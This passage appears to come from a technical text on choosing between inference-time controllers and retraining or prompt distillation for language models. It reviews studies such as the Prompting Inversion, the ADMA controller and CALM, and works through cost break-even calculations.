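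### Putting the old prompt back

A company that has distilled a prompt into its model might forget to delete the prompt. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving the prompt in place is often harmful. The table gives Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on medical questions.

| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 73.2% |
| Distilled | 74.8% | 65.3% |
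| Distilled with an added consistency goal | 74.7% | 75.3% |

After distillation, the prompt that had raised accuracy by 13.2 points lowered it by 9.5 points. With the prompt, the distilled model gave wrong answers to 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without it. Wang and colleagues found both a drop in accuracy and a high rate of correct answers becoming wrong in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task.

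The likely reason is that ordinary distillation trains only the answers given without the prompt, so the answers given with it can change unpredictably. The consistency goal in the last row adds a penalty when the two kinds of answer differ. This cut the share of spoiled answers to 1.6% on the medical questions and reduced it in 12 of the 14 combinations. The researchers trained only one model for each combination, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

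The share of spoiled answers is less informative when outputs are random. When one distilled model was given the old hints in Frozen Lake, a simple navigation game, it lost 41.2% of the games it had won without them. But each game was a single random attempt, and the model lost 47.4% of all games with the hints, so it would have lost some of these games by chance anyway. The fall in its overall win rate, from 63.8% without the hints to 52.6% with them, better measures the damage.

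### Replacing the model

A developer can use the same controller with a new model but has to repeat any retraining, because only the training data and method carry over, not the weights. Reusing the controller helps little, however, if it doesn't suit the new model.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reports a prompt that improved an older model's performance but hurt a newer one's, and calls this the Prompting Inversion. Khan gave the models school mathematics problems from GSM8K either alone, with a request to think step by step, or with strict rules to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem and no outside common sense.

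| Model | Problems | Problem alone | Step by step | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| gpt-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| gpt-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| gpt-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

The strict rules did better than the step-by-step prompt on gpt-4o but worse on gpt-5, where they did no better than giving the model the problem alone. On gpt-5, the strict rules led to 79 errors and the step-by-step prompt to 48, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p is about 0.006 or lower, regardless of how the errors overlap). On gpt-4o, the strict rules' advantage was only four problems in 100, which could easily be chance (p is at least 0.125).

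Khan thinks the rules stopped gpt-4o from making unjustified assumptions but made gpt-5 too literal. One problem says that a phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone, meaning that it is two years old. With the strict rules, gpt-5 answered three. This explanation is plausible, but in two of the four examples of mistakes that the rules supposedly prevented, gpt-4o also got the problem right with the step-by-step prompt. The study shows that an inversion can happen, but it covers only one kind of task and one company's models, so it doesn't show that inversions are common.

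In *Learning Adaptive Deliberation Control for Reliable Recognition with Multi-Agent Language Models*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate controller, ADMA, on models it had not been trained with. ADMA uses one frozen model in four roles: proposing an answer, challenging it, judging the arguments and coordinating the discussion. Small trained networks use a summary of the discussion, including how much the roles agree, to adjust settings such as how harshly the challenger criticises.

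The researchers trained these networks on 250 legal and 250 financial questions, with a frozen Gemini model in all four roles. They then used the networks with two Qwen models without further training. A simpler version of the controller had the same four roles but constant settings. The table gives accuracy on 250 questions per task, averaged over two runs.

| Task | Qwen3.5 alone | Qwen3.5, constant settings | Qwen3.5, ADMA | Qwen3.6 alone | Qwen3.6, ADMA |
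|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 59.0% | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.2% | 74.8% |
| Financial questions | 57.0% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 57.4% | 71.8% |
| Images (MMBench) | 65.6% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 76.2% |
| Images (MMStar) | 47.4% | 50.8% | 53.6% | 49.4% | 58.8% |

ADMA improved Qwen3.5 on every task, but a version with constant settings achieved more than half of each gain. The trained networks added about 3 points, some of which may have come from extra discussion, because ADMA had to hold at least two rounds while the version with constant settings could stop after one. So there is good evidence that the four-role arrangement works with a new model, but weaker evidence that the learned settings do. The researchers did not test constant settings on Qwen3.6.

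ADMA also typically used 14 to 19 times as many tokens as a direct answer. Without a comparison against, say, a vote among 15 direct answers, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra computation.

Whether a model upgrade makes the controller unnecessary depends on the task. On legal questions, switching to Qwen3.6 raised accuracy more than ADMA did, and adding ADMA to the new model lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, though that drop could be due to chance. On financial questions, Qwen3.6 alone was hardly better than Qwen3.5 alone, and ADMA still added 14.4 points.

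A training method can also stop working on a newer model. Wang and colleagues distilled medical prompts into two generations of Qwen. Distillation raised accuracy without the prompt from 51.4% to 58.9% on Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 71.2% to 69.3% on Qwen3-8B, where adding the prompt to the original model had raised accuracy only to 71.4%. The developer should therefore measure the new model without any fix before reapplying the prompt or the training.

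Lessons from one model sometimes transfer to another better through training than through a prompt. Ye and colleagues had a larger model write lessons from problems it had worked on. Putting these lessons in a smaller model's prompt lowered its performance, but distilling them into that model improved it.

### Shifting the task

The two image tests also show how well ADMA works on a new kind of task, since its networks were trained only on text. With Qwen3.5, its lead over constant settings was about the same on images (3.0 and 2.8 points) as on legal and financial questions (3.0 points each), although the MMStar result could be due to chance. Results varied widely by type of question. On MMStar, ADMA scored 15.9 points higher than Qwen3.5 alone on mathematics questions, but 9.5 points lower on questions about what a picture shows overall.

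For the booking assistant, a task shift might be a change in how users express dates. Suppose every test dialogue named a day, such as Friday, but users begin to write "the day after that". A ledger that looks for the names of days would miss the correction. A retrained model might interpret it correctly, or it might have learned only to copy the last day named. The developer would test both fixes, unchanged, on new dialogues to find out.

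Distillation can also cause forgetting. When Wang and colleagues distilled a medical prompt into Llama-3.1-8B, the model became substantially worse at identifying harmful text. The consistency goal reduced this damage. When Ye and colleagues distilled mathematics lessons into Qwen3-8B, its instruction-following score barely changed, going from 81.3% to 81.7%. These studies used different tasks and models, so a good result on one unrelated test doesn't rule out damage elsewhere.

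### Changing who runs the system

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the controller out, but a travel company has its own reasons to keep a ledger that prevents wrong bookings, so the developer can supply the ledger with the model and expect the company to use it. Removal is a risk mainly when the failure doesn't harm the person running the model, as with the biological knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. Retraining can also be undone, because anyone with the weights can train the model again, although O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted this well. Either fix can work on ordinary inputs and still fail under deliberate attack.

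New operators may also add controllers of their own. A model trained to work with one controller can do badly with another, and *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* describes a method, called CALM, that tries to prevent this by training with several. If C is the set of training controllers, CALM looks for weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = (1/|C|) · Σ E[reward of model θ with controller c],

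where the sum runs over the controllers c in C and E is the average over problems and attempts. At each step, the training program picks a controller and a problem at random and applies reinforcement learning to what the model wrote in every role.

The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B and 2,048 GSM8K problems. The six training controllers included a step-by-step prompt, a debate, and a cycle of criticism and revision. Of the six others kept for testing, three combined familiar roles in new ways, such as a debate followed by criticism, and three introduced new roles, such as a teacher and a student. The table gives average accuracy on new GSM8K problems.

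| Training | Six training controllers | New combinations | New roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 43.4% | 58.1% |
| Criticism and revision only | 36.3% | 45.8% | 53.5% |
| Debate only | 55.4% | 55.8% | 69.8% |
| Step-by-step prompt only | 71.0% | 67.9% | 74.9% |
| CALM, basic version | 73.5% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| CALM, balanced across roles | 73.7% | 70.7% | 69.9% |

The model trained only on debates scored 71.9% in a debate but 40.9% with the step-by-step prompt. Someone who tested it only in debates would have greatly overestimated how well it works elsewhere. It still did much better than the untrained model, which scored 16.8% with the step-by-step prompt. The untrained model may have scored low partly because the controllers require structured answers. Training penalised malformed answers, so some of the improvement could come from learning the format rather than from better mathematics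 or cooperation with controllers.

CALM's advantage over the best training with a single controller is small. Its basic version led by 2.0 points on new combinations and by 0.8 points on new roles. Balancing the training across roles gave the best result on new combinations but did worse on new roles than training with the step-by-step prompt alone. On a harder set of 40 competition problems, the basic version scored 26.3% with two of the new combinations, and step-by-step training scored 18.8%. The difference is only three problems per controller.

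Training with a simple prompt provided most of the benefit, and the choice of controller mattered more than the number. A developer who doesn't know how others will run a model should at least test it with several controllers before release.

### When retraining pays for itself

If both fixes meet the target, the choice may come down to cost. Suppose a controller adds $0.002 to each query and retraining costs $50,000 once. The costs are equal after

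$50,000 / $0.002 = 25 million queries.

At 100,000 queries a day, this takes 250 days. Retraining pays for itself much sooner if the controller is expensive. If a direct answer costs $0.001 and the controller uses 15 times as many tokens, as ADMA roughly does, the controller adds $0.014 per query, and retraining pays for itself after about 3.6 million queries.

The company may need to repeat either fix whenever it changes its model. Suppose that adapting and testing the cheaper controller costs $5,000 per model, while retraining costs $50,000. Retraining now saves money only if a model serves more than ($50,000 − $5,000) / $0.002 = 22.5 million queries before the company replaces it. The table gives the total cost over two years at 100,000 queries a day, or 73 million queries.

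| Fix | One model for two years | A new model every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | $151,000 | $166,000 |
| Retraining | $50,000 | $200,000 |

Retraining is much cheaper if the company keeps the same model, but the controller is cheaper if the model changes every six months. A controller that transfers to new models without changes would cost even less, though the company would have to pay for tests to confirm that it transfers.

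These figures leave out the failures that remain after each fix. If the retrained model fails on one fewer query per hundred than the controller does, and each failure costs $1 to correct, retraining saves another $0.01 per query. Over 73 million queries that is $730,000, far more than the $34,000 the company would save by using the controller and changing models every six months.
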